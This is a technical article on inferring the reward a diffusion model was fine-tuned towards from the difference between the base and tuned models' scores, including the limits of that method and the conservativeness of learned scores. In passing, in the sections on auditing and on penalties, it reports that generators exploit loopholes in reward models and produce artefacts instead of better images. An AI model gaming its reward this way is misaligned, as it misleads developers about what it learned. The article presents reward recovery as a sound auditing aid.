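# Recovering a reward from the difference between a base and a fine-tuned diffusion model

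## Diffusion models, scores and fine-tuning towards a reward

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Developers train the network to remove noise that they have added to real examples. Diffusion models now dominate image generation, and engineers also use them to plan movements and control robots.

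Training of this kind teaches a model to produce samples typical of its data, which may not be what people want. Developers therefore often fine-tune the model towards a reward, a function that assigns each sample a number, such as how well an image fits its prompt or how far a walking robot gets. This leaves two networks, the base model and the fine-tuned model, neither of which contains the reward as a separate part. Recovering the reward means inferring that function from the two networks.

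### From noise to data

Take a clean sample x_0, which for an image is a long list of pixel values. Its noisy version at noise level t is

x_t = sqrt(a)·x_0 + sqrt(1−a)·ε

where ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise and a is a number that depends on t. At t = 0, a equals 1 and the sample is clean. As t rises to T, a falls to 0 and only noise remains. In between, at a = 0.5, sample and noise each carry a weight of about 0.71. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, build the same formula from a chain of small steps, each of which shrinks the sample slightly and adds a little fresh noise. Sums of Gaussians are again Gaussian, so the chain collapses into one line and a developer can jump straight to any noise level.

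Applied to the whole dataset, the formula yields a distribution of noisy points at every t, with density p_t. At one end p_0 is the data distribution; at the other p_T is plain Gaussian noise, which is easy to sample. The way back from noise to data depends on the score,

score(x, t) = ∇ log p_t(x)

which is the gradient, with respect to the data point, of the log-density at noise level t. It is a vector of the same size as the data point, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. A network can learn it without knowing the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. That constant is an integral over all possible images and hopeless to compute, but the logarithm turns it into an added term and the gradient removes it.

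Anderson proved in 1982 that a noising process of this kind has an exact reverse. The developer knows how fast noising shrinks the sample and how fast it adds noise, so the score is the only unknown in the reverse process. To generate a sample, the program starts from pure noise and takes small steps, moving along the score and adding a little new noise each time. The classic sampler takes about 1,000 steps. Lai and colleagues describe a deterministic version that leaves out the new noise, halves the score term and still passes through the same distributions p_t.

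Most diffusion networks output a guess at the noise, from which the score follows. In training, the program draws a clean sample, a noise level and some noise ε, forms x_t, and penalizes the squared error between the network's output and ε. Many combinations of clean sample and noise could have produced the same x_t, so the best possible output is an average, the expected noise given x_t. To see how this relates to the score, fix one clean sample x_0. Then x_t is Gaussian with mean sqrt(a)·x_0 and variance 1−a, and the gradient of its log-density is

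−(x_t − sqrt(a)·x_0) / (1−a) = −ε / sqrt(1−a)

The score of the whole noisy distribution is the average of these gradients over the clean samples that could lie behind x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. Hence

score(x_t, t) = −(predicted noise) / sqrt(1−a)

Converting the predicted noise to a score involves dividing by √(1−a). This is tiny near the clean end, so a small error in the predicted noise becomes a large error in the score. At a = 0.9999, the error is multiplied by 100.

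Many newer models use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion but has slightly different conventions. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which t runs from 0 to 1, the noisy sample is x_t = (1−t)·x_0 + t·ε, and the network predicts the velocity ε − x_0. The predicted noise is then x_t + (1−t)·velocity, and dividing it by −t gives the score. Results about scores therefore also apply to these models.

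### Guidance

Since the score is all that sampling takes from the network, adding a vector to it redirects the result. Suppose c is a label such as "dog" and p_t(c | x) is the probability that the noisy image x carries it. Taking logarithms and gradients in Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p_t(x | c) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log p_t(c | x)

The left side is the score of a model that generates only dogs, and the right side is the sum of the ordinary score and the gradient of a scalar function, the classifier's log-probability. Classifier guidance applies this equation directly. Developers train a classifier on noisy images, then add its gradient, multiplied by a guidance scale, to the score at each sampling step. According to Lai and colleagues, a scale above 1 typically makes the images match the label more closely but vary less.

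Classifier-free guidance uses the same identity in reverse. One network learns the score both with and without the label, because training blanks out the label for a fraction of the examples, typically a tenth. The difference between the two scores then replaces the classifier's gradient. Standard image-generation practice therefore already treats a difference of scores as the gradient of a scalar function that nobody trained directly.

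A reward can take the classifier's place. However, Lai and colleagues show that adding the gradient of an arbitrary function at every noise level does not generally produce samples from the distribution reweighted by that function, even if the scores and the numerical integration are exact. The function has to change with the noise level in a particular way. The function that works is the soft value function, which *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) defines from the rewards of all the clean samples that a noisy point could come from.

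### Plans and actions as data

x_0 does not have to be an image. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) makes it a plan, represented as an array in which each column holds the state of the world and the action to take at one moment. Its model, Diffuser, denoises all columns together, so an early action can depend on where the plan ends up. This setup has two unrelated kinds of time, the noise level and the position within the plan.

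Diffuser learns from recorded trajectories without using rewards. A second network, trained to predict the total reward of a noisy plan, supplies the guidance gradient. At every denoising step, the program also replaces the first state in the plan with the agent's actual state. The agent executes the first action, then plans again. The same diffusion model can be used for a new task by replacing the reward network.

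Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, model actions only. Given the latest observations, their network denoises a short sequence of robot actions, the robot carries out some of them, and the cycle repeats. The approach works well when there are several good ways to act. For example, a robot arm that has to get behind a block can go round it on the left or on the right, but a policy that averaged the two would run into the block. Chi and colleagues measured an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks. *Task-Prototype Guided Flow Matching for Few-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Robot Manipulation* (2026) treats Diffusion Policy as a strong baseline, and *Compose Your Policies!* (2025) lists several large robot models that generate their actions by diffusion or flow matching.

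The score of a model like this is a gradient with respect to every action in the sequence and, in Diffuser, every state. The corresponding reward is a function of the whole sequence.

### Tuning towards a reward

Write p_base for the distribution of samples from the base model and r(x) for the reward. Tuning looks for a distribution p that maximizes

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − beta·KL(p ‖ p_base)

The first term is the expected reward of samples from p. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, E_p[log p(x) − log p_base(x)], which is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient beta > 0 sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Without this penalty, the optimal p would produce only the highest-reward samples, however odd they looked. For a text-to-image model, the reward and both distributions also depend on the prompt, which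 the formulas leave out.

Xu and colleagues call this the canonical objective, and its optimum has a closed form. Define the reward-tilted distribution

q(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/beta) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes q integrate to 1 (it has to be finite). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = beta·[log q(x) − log p_base(x) + log Z]

Put this into J. The terms with log p_base cancel, and what remains is

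J(p) = beta·log Z − beta·KL(p ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and is zero only when p = q, so q is the unique optimum. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives the same optimum with Lagrange multipliers.

The tilted distribution multiplies the base model's probability of each sample by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If two samples are equally likely under the base model and one has a reward higher by 1, then at beta = 1 the tuned model should produce the higher-reward sample about 2.7 times as often as the other. At beta = 0.1 the ratio is about 22,000. A sample with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after tilting, whatever its reward.

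*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that developers use in practice. One is reinforcement learning, which treats each denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to high rewards more likely. The other, which requires a differentiable reward, backpropagates the reward's gradient through the sampling steps into the weights. A third method, used by Diffusion-DPO among others, trains directly on pairs of samples in which people preferred one to the other.

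It is less certain how close real tuning comes to the tilted distribution. The probability of a finished sample under a diffusion model has no closed form, because it sums over every denoising path that could produce that sample. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) notes that developers therefore usually replace the KL divergence between the distributions of final samples with one computed step by step. In the ideal case, where only the finished sample earns a reward and the starting noise carries no information about how that sample will turn out, the best step-by-step solution still produces samples from q.

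The choice of reference model can cause bigger problems. DiffusionNFT trains on noised samples with reward labels, and its loss looks nothing like J. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that its ideal optimum is still an exponentially tilted distribution, as long as the reference model stays fixed. If the developer keeps replacing the reference with the latest version of the model, the tilts can accumulate. Someone comparing the final model with the original base would then find a stronger tilt than any single round of training aimed for, and might not know which beta to assume.

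### Asking for the reward back

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain given behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Behaviour alone does not determine the reward, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so every method has to add assumptions. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, trace most earlier work to the maximum-entropy framework, which assumes that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Algorithms in this framework alternate between improving an estimate of the reward and training a policy for that estimate, which often requires access to the environment or a simulator of it.

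Someone who only wants to copy the behaviour does not need to recover the reward. Nuti and colleagues give several reasons for wanting the reward: it may carry over to other environments, it can be combined with other rewards, and it helps people understand what an agent is doing. For a fine-tuned diffusion model, the last reason seems the most pressing.

In the tuned model, the objective exists only as changes spread across millions of weights. The developer may keep the reward model private, or may have trained on preference pairs without one. Lamba and colleagues warn that a generator can exploit loopholes in a reward without making better images, so even a developer who has the reward cannot be sure that the model learned it. A recovered reward would be a function that an auditor could run on any sample and compare with the stated goal.

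Nuti and colleagues consider two diffusion models. The base model generates trajectories without regard to any reward, and the expert model, which corresponds to the fine-tuned model, generates trajectories that are optimal under an undisclosed reward. Nuti and colleagues look for a scalar function whose gradient, added to the base model's score as guidance, brings the base model's output close to the expert's. Fine-tuning produces a similar pair whenever the developer keeps the original weights. Anyone who has both networks can evaluate them at any noisy point and noise level, without a simulator or reward labels.

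## What the difference between two scores measures

To compute the difference, we evaluate both networks on the same noisy point at the same noise level and subtract the base model's score from the tuned model's. The result is a vector with as many entries as the data point. If tuning has reached the reward-tilted distribution q, this vector has an exact meaning that depends on the noise level.

### The identity

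On clean data the meaning follows in one line. The constant Z in the tilted distribution does not depend on x, so taking the gradient of log q(x) removes it, and subtracting the base model's score leaves

∇ log q(x) − ∇ log p_base(x) = ∇r(x)/beta

The score difference multiplied by beta is the gradient of the reward. It measures how fast the reward changes with each pixel or planned action. Integrating it along a path from one sample to another gives the difference in reward between them.

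At a higher noise level, the tuned model's score belongs to a noised version of q. Write k(x_t | x_0) for the Gaussian density of the noisy point given the clean sample. Averaging k over q gives

q_t(x_t) = ∫ k(x_t | x_0)·p_base(x_0)·exp(r(x_0)/beta) dx_0 / Z

The product k·p_base is the joint density of clean and noisy samples under the base model. It equals p_t(x_t), the base model's density at noise level t, times the probability of x_0 given x_t. Pulling p_t(x_t) out of the integral leaves

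q_t(x_t) = p_t(x_t)·E_base[exp(r(x_0)/beta) | x_t] / Z

The expectation runs over all the clean samples that could lie behind x_t. Its logarithm, times beta, is the soft value function:

V_t(x_t) = beta·log E_base[exp(r(x_0)/beta) | x_t]

Taking logarithms and gradients once more,

score difference at x_t = ∇V_t(x_t)/beta

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) treats this equation as the common target of many fine-tuning methods and argues that they differ mainly in how they estimate ∇V_t and how strongly they apply it at each noise level. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu et al., 2026) builds the same split into the network by freezing the pretrained model and training a small side network to supply the correction.

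With no noise, only one clean sample is possible, so V_0 is the reward. At pure noise, x_T carries no information about the clean sample, so V_T is the same everywhere and the score difference is zero. In between, the soft value V_t is a kind of average reward that gives more weight to higher rewards. If a noisy point is equally likely to come from either of two clean samples, with rewards 0 and 1, the ordinary average is 0.5, whereas the soft value is 0.62 at beta = 1 and 0.93 at beta = 0.1. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* shows that the soft value and the ordinary average agree to leading order when rewards vary little compared with beta.

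There is another way to see what the difference measures. A score equals (sqrt(a)·E[x_0 | x_t] − x_t)/(1−a), where E[x_0 | x_t] is the model's best guess at the clean sample. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels x_t:

score difference = sqrt(a)/(1−a) · (tuned model's guess − base model's guess)

The difference between the two scores shows how far, and in which direction, fine-tuning has moved the model's guess of the clean sample. When the reward tilts the base distribution only weakly, *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues, 2025) reduces this shift to a covariance between the clean sample and its reward, taken over the clean samples that could lie behind x_t. The difference at a noisy image therefore depends on how the reward varies across its possible clean versions, and does not directly give the reward's slope at any one of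 them.

### Two examples in one dimension

Let the base distribution be N(0, 1). Noising leaves it unchanged because the variance stays at a + (1−a) = 1, so the base score is −x at every noise level.

If the base model is N(0, 1), the reward is r(x) = 3x, and beta = 2, then the tuned density is proportional to the base density times exp(1.5x), which is N(1.5, 1). The clean scores are −x for the base model and −(x − 1.5) for the tuned one. They differ by 1.5 everywhere, which is the reward's slope of 3 divided by beta. Noising shrinks the tuned model's mean to 1.5·sqrt(a), and the score difference shrinks by the same factor, to 0.75 at a = 0.25. Multiplying that difference by beta gives 1.5, which is only half the reward gradient.

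Here the noise only changes the scale. With a reward that has a peak, it also moves the peak. Let r(x)/beta = −(x−2)²/2, which is highest at x = 2. The tilted distribution is N(1, 1/2), a compromise between the base model's preference for 0 and the reward's preference for 2. Its clean score is −2(x−1), so the difference is 2 − x and vanishes at x = 2, where the reward peaks. After noising, the tuned model has mean sqrt(a) and variance 1 − a/2, and the difference becomes

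sqrt(a)·(2 − sqrt(a)·x) / (2 − a)

The difference is zero at x = 2/sqrt(a), which is 2.83 when a = 0.5. At x = 2 it is positive, about 0.28, which would suggest that the reward is still rising there. This happens because V_t rates a noisy point by the clean samples it leads to. Under the base model, a noisy point at 2.83 has an expected clean sample of exactly 2, so V_t is highest there.

| a | Linear reward: difference | Quadratic reward: where the difference vanishes | Quadratic reward: slope of the difference |
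|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 1.50 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.49 | 2.01 | −0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 2.83 | −0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.00 | −0.14 |

When the data form several clusters, the distortion also varies with position. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with a two-dimensional base distribution made of three equally likely Gaussians with unit variance, centred at (3, −1.73), (−3, −1.73) and (0, 3.46). The reward is half the horizontal coordinate plus 3, with beta = 1. Tilting a Gaussian by a linear reward gives another Gaussian, so both noised distributions have closed forms, and Lee and colleagues used the exact score difference as the ground truth for the value gradient. On clean data, this difference equals the reward's slope, which is 0.5 horizontally at every point. At a = 0.5, the same formulas give about 0.35 at the centre of the right-hand cluster and about 1.70 halfway between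 the two lower clusters. The difference is larger between the clusters because a point there could still end up in either one, and the right-hand cluster has a higher reward.

A reward therefore has to be read near zero noise. Work on guidance supports this. In *VaLoP*, Kim (2026) analysed three common ways of estimating the value gradient and found that their errors vanish at low noise and grow as more clean samples become possible. One of these methods takes the reward's gradient at the model's current guess of the clean sample. When Kim applied it for a single step on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, an automated human-preference score rose less than half as much at high noise as at low noise.

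Converting predicted noise to a score magnifies the network's errors as the noise level approaches zero. At a = 0.99, where both one-dimensional examples are within about 2% of their clean values, the conversion multiplies the errors by ten. The best noise level for reading a reward is therefore probably small, but not the smallest available.

### What stays unknown

Adding a constant to the reward changes only Z, so the score difference cannot recover the constant. In the three-Gaussian experiment, the "plus 3" has no effect on either model. A text-to-image model has one such constant per prompt, because the tilted distribution is normalized separately for each prompt. The score difference can therefore show that one zebra picture has a higher reward than another for the same prompt, but not whether zebra pictures have higher rewards than pictures for a different prompt.

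The reward's scale also can't be recovered unless beta is known. A reward of 3x with beta = 2 produces the same tuned model as a reward of 1.5x with beta = 1. Without beta, we can still recover rankings and the location of peaks, but not the size of a reward difference. Even a published beta can mislead. Lee and colleagues had to reconcile several conventions, including papers in which beta stands for the inverse of the penalty strength. The code for one method, SQDF, averages the penalty over the d coordinates of the image representation and drops a factor of one half, so the effective coefficient is 2/d times the reported one. For image models, d is in the thousands.

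Finally, the difference is uninformative in regions where neither model generates samples. A network learns scores from noised training examples and extrapolates far from them, so the difference there may look like a reward gradient but be unrelated to the reward.

If two distant clusters are equally likely under the base model, and the reward is 0 throughout one and 1 throughout the other, the tuned model at beta = 1 draws 73% of its samples from the cluster with reward 1. The density within each cluster keeps its shape, so on clean data the score difference is zero wherever there are samples. Tuning changes the score only in the empty gap between the clusters and at higher noise levels, where the clusters overlap. The score difference at near-zero noise therefore shows how the reward varies within a cluster, but comparing rewards between clusters requires the higher noise levels and the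 soft value function.

Some practical rewards are close to this case. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains what the prompt describes. This depends far more on layout than on fine detail. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues concentrated reward training on the noisiest four of nine denoising steps and added a penalty at the other five that kept the model's score near the base model's. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.63 to 0.97. An auditor who compared such a model with its base near zero noise could easily conclude that little had changed.

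### Whether fine-tuning reaches the tilted distribution

Everything so far has assumed that the tuned model samples from q. In practice, several things can keep it away.

Training starts at the base model, where the score difference is zero, and developers stop after some budget, possibly before training converges. In the runs that Lee and colleagues report, the maximum length ranged from 100 to 420 epochs across experiments. Their theory identifies the target of training and relies on earlier results to show that training converges to it.

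The one-dimensional examples show how stopping training early can affect the score difference. Suppose training is plain gradient ascent on the objective J, adjusting the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian that starts at N(0, 1). With the linear reward, the mean climbs from 0 towards 1.5. If the developer stops halfway, the clean score difference is 0.75, the same as for a fully trained model with beta = 4, so little is lost, since beta may be unknown anyway. With the quadratic reward, the mean and variance approach their targets at different speeds. When the mean is halfway, at 0.5, the variance is 0.625 and the difference is zero at x = 1.33. No choice of beta gives that result, because after full training the zero is at 2 for every beta. Real networks have millions of parameters that learn at different speeds, so early stopping could distort a recovered reward in ways that are hard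 to predict.

**No penalty.** Many methods omit the KL penalty or give it little weight. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) observe in *Adjoint Matching* that most earlier methods for fine-tuning diffusion models largely ignore the base distribution and focus on the reward. With beta = 0, there is no tilted distribution to reach. Lee and colleagues note that their formula for the training gradient still works in this case, but that the split into a base score plus a value gradient no longer strictly applies. In the linear example, the mean would keep rising throughout training, so the score difference would depend on when training stopped. With the quadratic reward, the model would collapse onto x = 2.

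Image models behave similarly. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how aggressive optimization can reduce variety and cause drift from the pretrained distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues warn that images can show artefacts when tuning exploits loopholes in the reward model. The score difference would then point towards the artefacts. An auditor could learn something useful about the model from this, but it would be a poor guide to what the developer wanted.

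**Penalties on the path.** The step-by-step penalty that usually replaces the KL divergence between finished samples is the squared difference between the two models' outputs along the denoising path. With suitable weights this equals the KL divergence between whole denoising paths, which splits into two parts:

KL(paths) = KL(finished samples) + average KL(paths leading to the same finished sample)

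The last term is never negative, so the path penalty is an upper bound on the intended one. As Passaro and colleagues point out, the path penalty also penalizes the model for changing its route to a sample, even if the distribution of finished samples stays the same. In the ideal solution, the tuned process noises each finished sample the same way the base model does, so the extra term is zero and the two penalties are equal for q. Training that falls short of the ideal doesn't guarantee this, and many methods also replace the correct weights with heuristic ones.

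**Memory of the starting noise.** Even with perfect training and a correctly weighted path penalty, the tuned model can miss q. Standard fine-tuning cannot change how often each starting noise x_T occurs. It can only improve what follows. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the optimum is then

p(x_T, x_0) = p_base(x_T, x_0)·exp((r(x_0) − V_T(x_T))/beta)

where V_T(x_T) is the soft value of the starting noise under the sampler in use. Starting points that lead to good samples get no extra weight, because subtracting V_T removes their advantage. The extreme case is a deterministic sampler. There x_T fixes x_0, so V_T(x_T) equals r(x_0), the exponent is zero, and this kind of fine-tuning has no effect at all.

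In less extreme cases of the Gaussian examples, the error depends on rho, the correlation between starting noise and finished sample under the base sampler. With the linear reward, the tuned model becomes N(1.5·(1−rho²), 1), so the recovered slope is 1−rho² times the true slope. With the quadratic reward and rho² = 0.5, the tuned model has mean 0.67 and variance 0.56, and the clean score difference is zero at 1.5 instead of 2. Neither reading the scores at zero noise nor knowing beta corrects these errors.

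The remedy is to add enough noise early in sampling that the finished sample is independent of x_T. V_T is then constant and the optimum is q. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a noise schedule memoryless. The classic stochastic diffusion sampler is memoryless, but the deterministic samplers that are now common, including the usual one for flow matching, are not. In a one-dimensional test, fine-tuning with a constant noise level gave biased distributions, while fine-tuning with the memoryless schedule reproduced the tilted distribution.

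Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also prove that, within the family of samplers they study, only one memoryless schedule keeps the usual relation between the network's output and the score after tuning. Reward recovery depends on that relation to convert outputs to scores. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that a model tuned on a schedule with memory must therefore be sampled with that same schedule.

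Developers nevertheless have reasons to depart from the recipe. The memoryless schedule requires infinite noise at the start, so any implementation has to limit it, and *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) warns that the large early noise may weaken the reward signal. Instead of using this schedule, Yang and colleagues let the controller also change the distribution of the starting noise. Someone who has only the finished weights may not know which approach the developer took.

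The exact value gradient ∇V_t is intractable for images, so training uses estimates. In their three-Gaussian experiment, Lee and colleagues found that estimates based on a reward gradient one step ahead were badly biased at high noise. Estimates from complete denoising runs were unbiased but needed many more samples.

Many methods also aim at a slightly different function, the "hard" value, which is the expected reward of the finished sample under the tuned model. The soft value subtracts the KL penalties that the model is expected to accumulate over the remaining steps. Practical code often uses the gradient of the hard value and adds a separate KL correction at each step. Lee and colleagues show that this is closely related to the soft gradient but not identical. For the ideal tuned model in the quadratic example, the hard gradient is the soft one divided by 2−a, so the two agree on clean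 data and the hard gradient is a third smaller at a = 0.5. Using the hard gradient should therefore cause little error in a reward read near zero noise.

Weights that depend on the noise level can have a larger effect. VGG-Flow, a method for flow-matching models, trains towards the estimated value gradient times a factor. When the target is expressed as a score using Lee and colleagues' formulas, this factor is (1−t)³/t. It is 0.25 at t = 0.5 and about 7.3 at t = 0.1, and it grows without limit as t approaches 0, the clean end. If training met this target exactly, the difference near zero noise would point in the right direction, but its size would depend mostly on the noise level at which it was measured.

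**Other penalties.** Passaro and colleagues propose adding a penalty on the whole distribution of outputs, such as a penalty for generating images that resemble each other. They prove that the optimum is still an exponential tilt of the base model, but by an "effective reward", which is the original reward plus a term for each sample's contribution to the penalty. A perfect recovery method would return this sum, and the two scores alone would not be enough to separate the original reward from the penalty term.

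Yang and colleagues allow any member of a wider family, the f-divergences, in place of the KL divergence. If a chi-squared penalty acted directly on finished samples, for instance, the optimal density ratio would grow linearly with reward instead of exponentially, and would be zero where the reward was low enough. The score difference would then be the gradient of the logarithm of a linear function of the reward. The recovered reward would still rank better samples higher, but the differences between their rewards would be wrong.

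### What the difference means when the assumption fails

One statement holds however the developer produced the tuned model. On clean data, the difference between two true scores is

∇ log p_tuned(x) − ∇ log p_base(x) = ∇ log [p_tuned(x)/p_base(x)]

The difference between the two scores points towards samples that the tuned model has made more common relative to the base model. Multiplying the log-ratio of the tuned density to the base density by any chosen beta gives a reward for which the tuned model would be the exact optimum, provided that it assigns no probability where the base model assigns none. This reward matches the developer's, up to constant and scale, only if training reached the tilted distribution.

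In the early-stopping example, the two scores cancel at 1.33 because samples near 1.33 grew in frequency by the largest factor. This accurately describes the half-trained model but misidentifies what its developer was rewarding. So if an auditor finds a gap between the recovered reward and the stated goal, the developer may have used a different reward, or the model may have exploited the stated one, learned only part of it, or been trained in a way that diluted it.

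At higher noise levels, the corresponding log-ratio compares the noised versions of the two distributions. If a model was fine-tuned on a noise schedule with memory, its output may not be the score of its own noised samples, and then the difference between the two models' outputs is not the gradient of this log-ratio. The difference may not be the gradient of any function, because the networks can output any vector at each point.

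## When the score difference is not the gradient of any reward

A vector field is conservative if it is the gradient of some scalar function. A true score is conservative because it is the gradient of a log-density, and the difference between two true scores is also conservative. A trained network only approximates the score, and the usual architecture does not guarantee that its output is conservative.

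### A reward that depends on the route

Suppose that the true score difference in two dimensions is the gradient of a function R(x, y), and that network error adds the field c·(−y, x), which circles the origin. To recover the difference in reward between two points, we integrate the resulting field along a path between them.

Suppose we integrate the score difference once counterclockwise around the unit circle. At angle θ the position is (cos θ, sin θ) and the error is c·(−sin θ, cos θ), which points along the direction of travel. The true gradient contributes nothing, because R ends at the value it started from. The error contributes c times the circumference, or 2πc, so the integral gives a nonzero reward difference between the starting point and itself. Paths between different points also give wrong reward differences. Going from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) along the upper half of the circle adds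 πc to the difference, and going along the lower half subtracts πc.

One test for a conservative field is therefore that the sum round every closed loop must be zero. Another test uses the Jacobian, the matrix J whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which component i of the field changes with coordinate j. If the field is a gradient, these entries are second derivatives of one function, and the order of differentiation does not matter, so J is symmetric. For c·(−y, x), the off-diagonal entries are −c and c, so J is symmetric only if c = 0. Conversely, if J is symmetric everywhere in a region without holes, the field is a gradient there (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*).

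### The closest field that is a gradient

Nuti and colleagues start from the more general problem of finding a term h that, when added to the base model's drift (the non-random part of each step), makes the base model follow the tuned model's path. Both models' reverse processes start from the same noise and use the same random noise at every step.

Their Theorem 4.1 proves that only one h, the tuned model's drift minus the base model's, makes the guided base model's paths match the tuned model's at every moment with probability 1. The theorem assumes that both processes use the same noise strength g(t) and that the drifts do not change arbitrarily fast from point to point. Subtracting one path from the other cancels the shared noise, so if the paths coincide, the base drift plus h must equal the tuned drift all along them. Because the noise can carry a path into any region, this equality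 must hold everywhere. In a diffusion model the drift contains the score multiplied by g(t)², so the drift difference is g(t)² times the score difference. Guidance by a scalar function therefore reproduces the tuned model's paths only if the function's gradient equals the score difference.

Matching paths is a stronger requirement than matching distributions. Suppose the base model's density is a round Gaussian centred at the origin. Adding c·(−y, x) to its score changes every path by pushing samples around the origin, but the distribution stays the same because as many samples arrive at each place as leave it. Many different fields can therefore turn the base distribution into the tuned one, but only the drift difference gives the tuned paths. If the score difference is not conservative, no reward can reproduce those paths, though some reward may still reproduce the distribution.

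With exact scores, a suitable function exists at each noise level and is unique up to a constant, which can differ between noise levels. For trained networks, Nuti and colleagues settle for the closest conservative field. Write d(x) for the score difference at a fixed noise level t. Their Proposition 4.3 chooses the field h_t that minimizes

∫ ‖h_t(x) − d(x)‖² dx

over all gradients and limits of gradients. This is a projection, like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane, so the closest field exists and is unique. A limit of gradients may not have a well-behaved function behind it, but the proposition shows that ordinary gradients come as close to h_t as desired. The definition of the relative reward therefore includes a tolerance. For any ε > 0, an ε-relative reward function of the two models is a scalar function ρ(x, t) such that

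∫ ‖∇ρ(x, t) − h_t(x)‖² dx < ε

at every noise level above zero.

Both integrals cover all of space and weigh every region equally, including regions where neither model generates samples. They also require the squared score difference to have a finite integral, which rules out some simple cases. In the one-dimensional example with a linear reward, the clean score difference was 1.5 at every point, so the integral of its square over the whole line is infinite.

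Nuti and colleagues' training loss replaces the integral with an average over noised data. In the linear example the average squared difference is finite, at 2.25, so the problem disappears. It also makes sense to ignore regions where the networks had no training data. But the loss and the definition now describe different projections. The two agree if the score difference is a gradient, but otherwise the fitted reward depends on the data used for the average.

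A two-dimensional version of the linear example shows how. The base model is a round Gaussian centred at (0, 0), the tuned model is the same Gaussian centred at (1.5, 0), and the true clean score difference is (1.5, 0). Suppose the tuned network has an error of 0.1·(−y, x − 1.5). This error circles the tuned model's centre, so it does not change the tuned model's density. If the fit averages over the tuned model's samples, it discards the error completely and returns the correct slope.

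If the fit averages over the base model's samples, it discards the circular part of the error, 0.1·(−y, x), but keeps the constant part, (0, −0.15), which is the gradient of −0.15y. The fitted reward therefore falls as y rises, although neither model's distribution favours lower values of y. Averaging over the tuned model's samples does not always avoid this problem, because an error in the base network that circles the base model's centre would then have the same effect.

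### Measurements on trained networks

Vuong, McCann and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?*, applied both tests to image models. They trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a second version of the network on compressed 8 × 8 representations of the digits. They also tested models for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

For the loop test, Vuong and colleagues built closed paths in three ways. The first was a random walk forced to return to its start, which may stray into regions the network was not trained on. The second paired up the entries of the noise vector and rotated every pair through a full circle, which keeps the noise equally probable throughout. The third connected several noisy versions of the same image while staying at the distance from the clean image where noisy versions normally lie. The sums around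 these paths did not vanish, even after the researchers divided them by a measure of path length and distance from the origin. The full Jacobian required too much computation, so for the symmetry test they drew 64 outputs and 64 inputs at random, computed that part of the matrix for 256 samples per noise level, and found that it was not symmetric.

These tests establish that the networks are not exactly conservative. To judge the size of the violation, Chao and colleagues used

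‖J − Jᵀ‖² / (4‖J‖²)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. This is the share of the squared Jacobian that belongs to its antisymmetric part, and it is zero for a gradient. For a standard network it was 0.0019 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.0007 on small ImageNet pictures. Because these are squared quantities, the CIFAR-10 figure means that the antisymmetric part was about 4% as large as the Jacobian.

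In a physics application, the share was much smaller. Tan, Aarts and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories*, trained diffusion models to generate configurations of a field on a grid, for which the exact clean score is known. On a 128 × 128 grid, the share fell from about one half in an untrained network to about 0.00001 late in training. The exact score gave about 10⁻¹⁵, which is numerical rounding, so rounding does not explain the asymmetry that remained in the trained network.

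The violation tends to be worst at low noise. Tan and colleagues found that, late in training, it was largest at the lowest of the three noise levels they tested. They attribute this to a training loss that gives low noise little weight. Thornton, Béthune and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo*, likewise found that a network trained on animal faces was approximately conservative except near zero noise. This is a problem for recovering a reward, which has to be read at low noise.

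*Score Shocks* (Sarkar, 2026) proves that exact noising keeps a conservative score conservative, so the asymmetry in a trained network must come from approximation, discretization or modelling error.

### Why sampling tolerates the error

*Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) explains why networks can generate good images even if their learned scores are not gradients. Let e be the error in the score and p the density at some noise level. The error affects how the density evolves only through the divergence of p·e, which measures the net flow of probability out of each point. Any error splits uniquely into a gradient and a remainder r for which the divergence of p·r is zero. The remainder moves samples without changing the density, like the circular field on a round Gaussian. If the error has no gradient part, the model generates exactly the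 right distribution, however large the error is.

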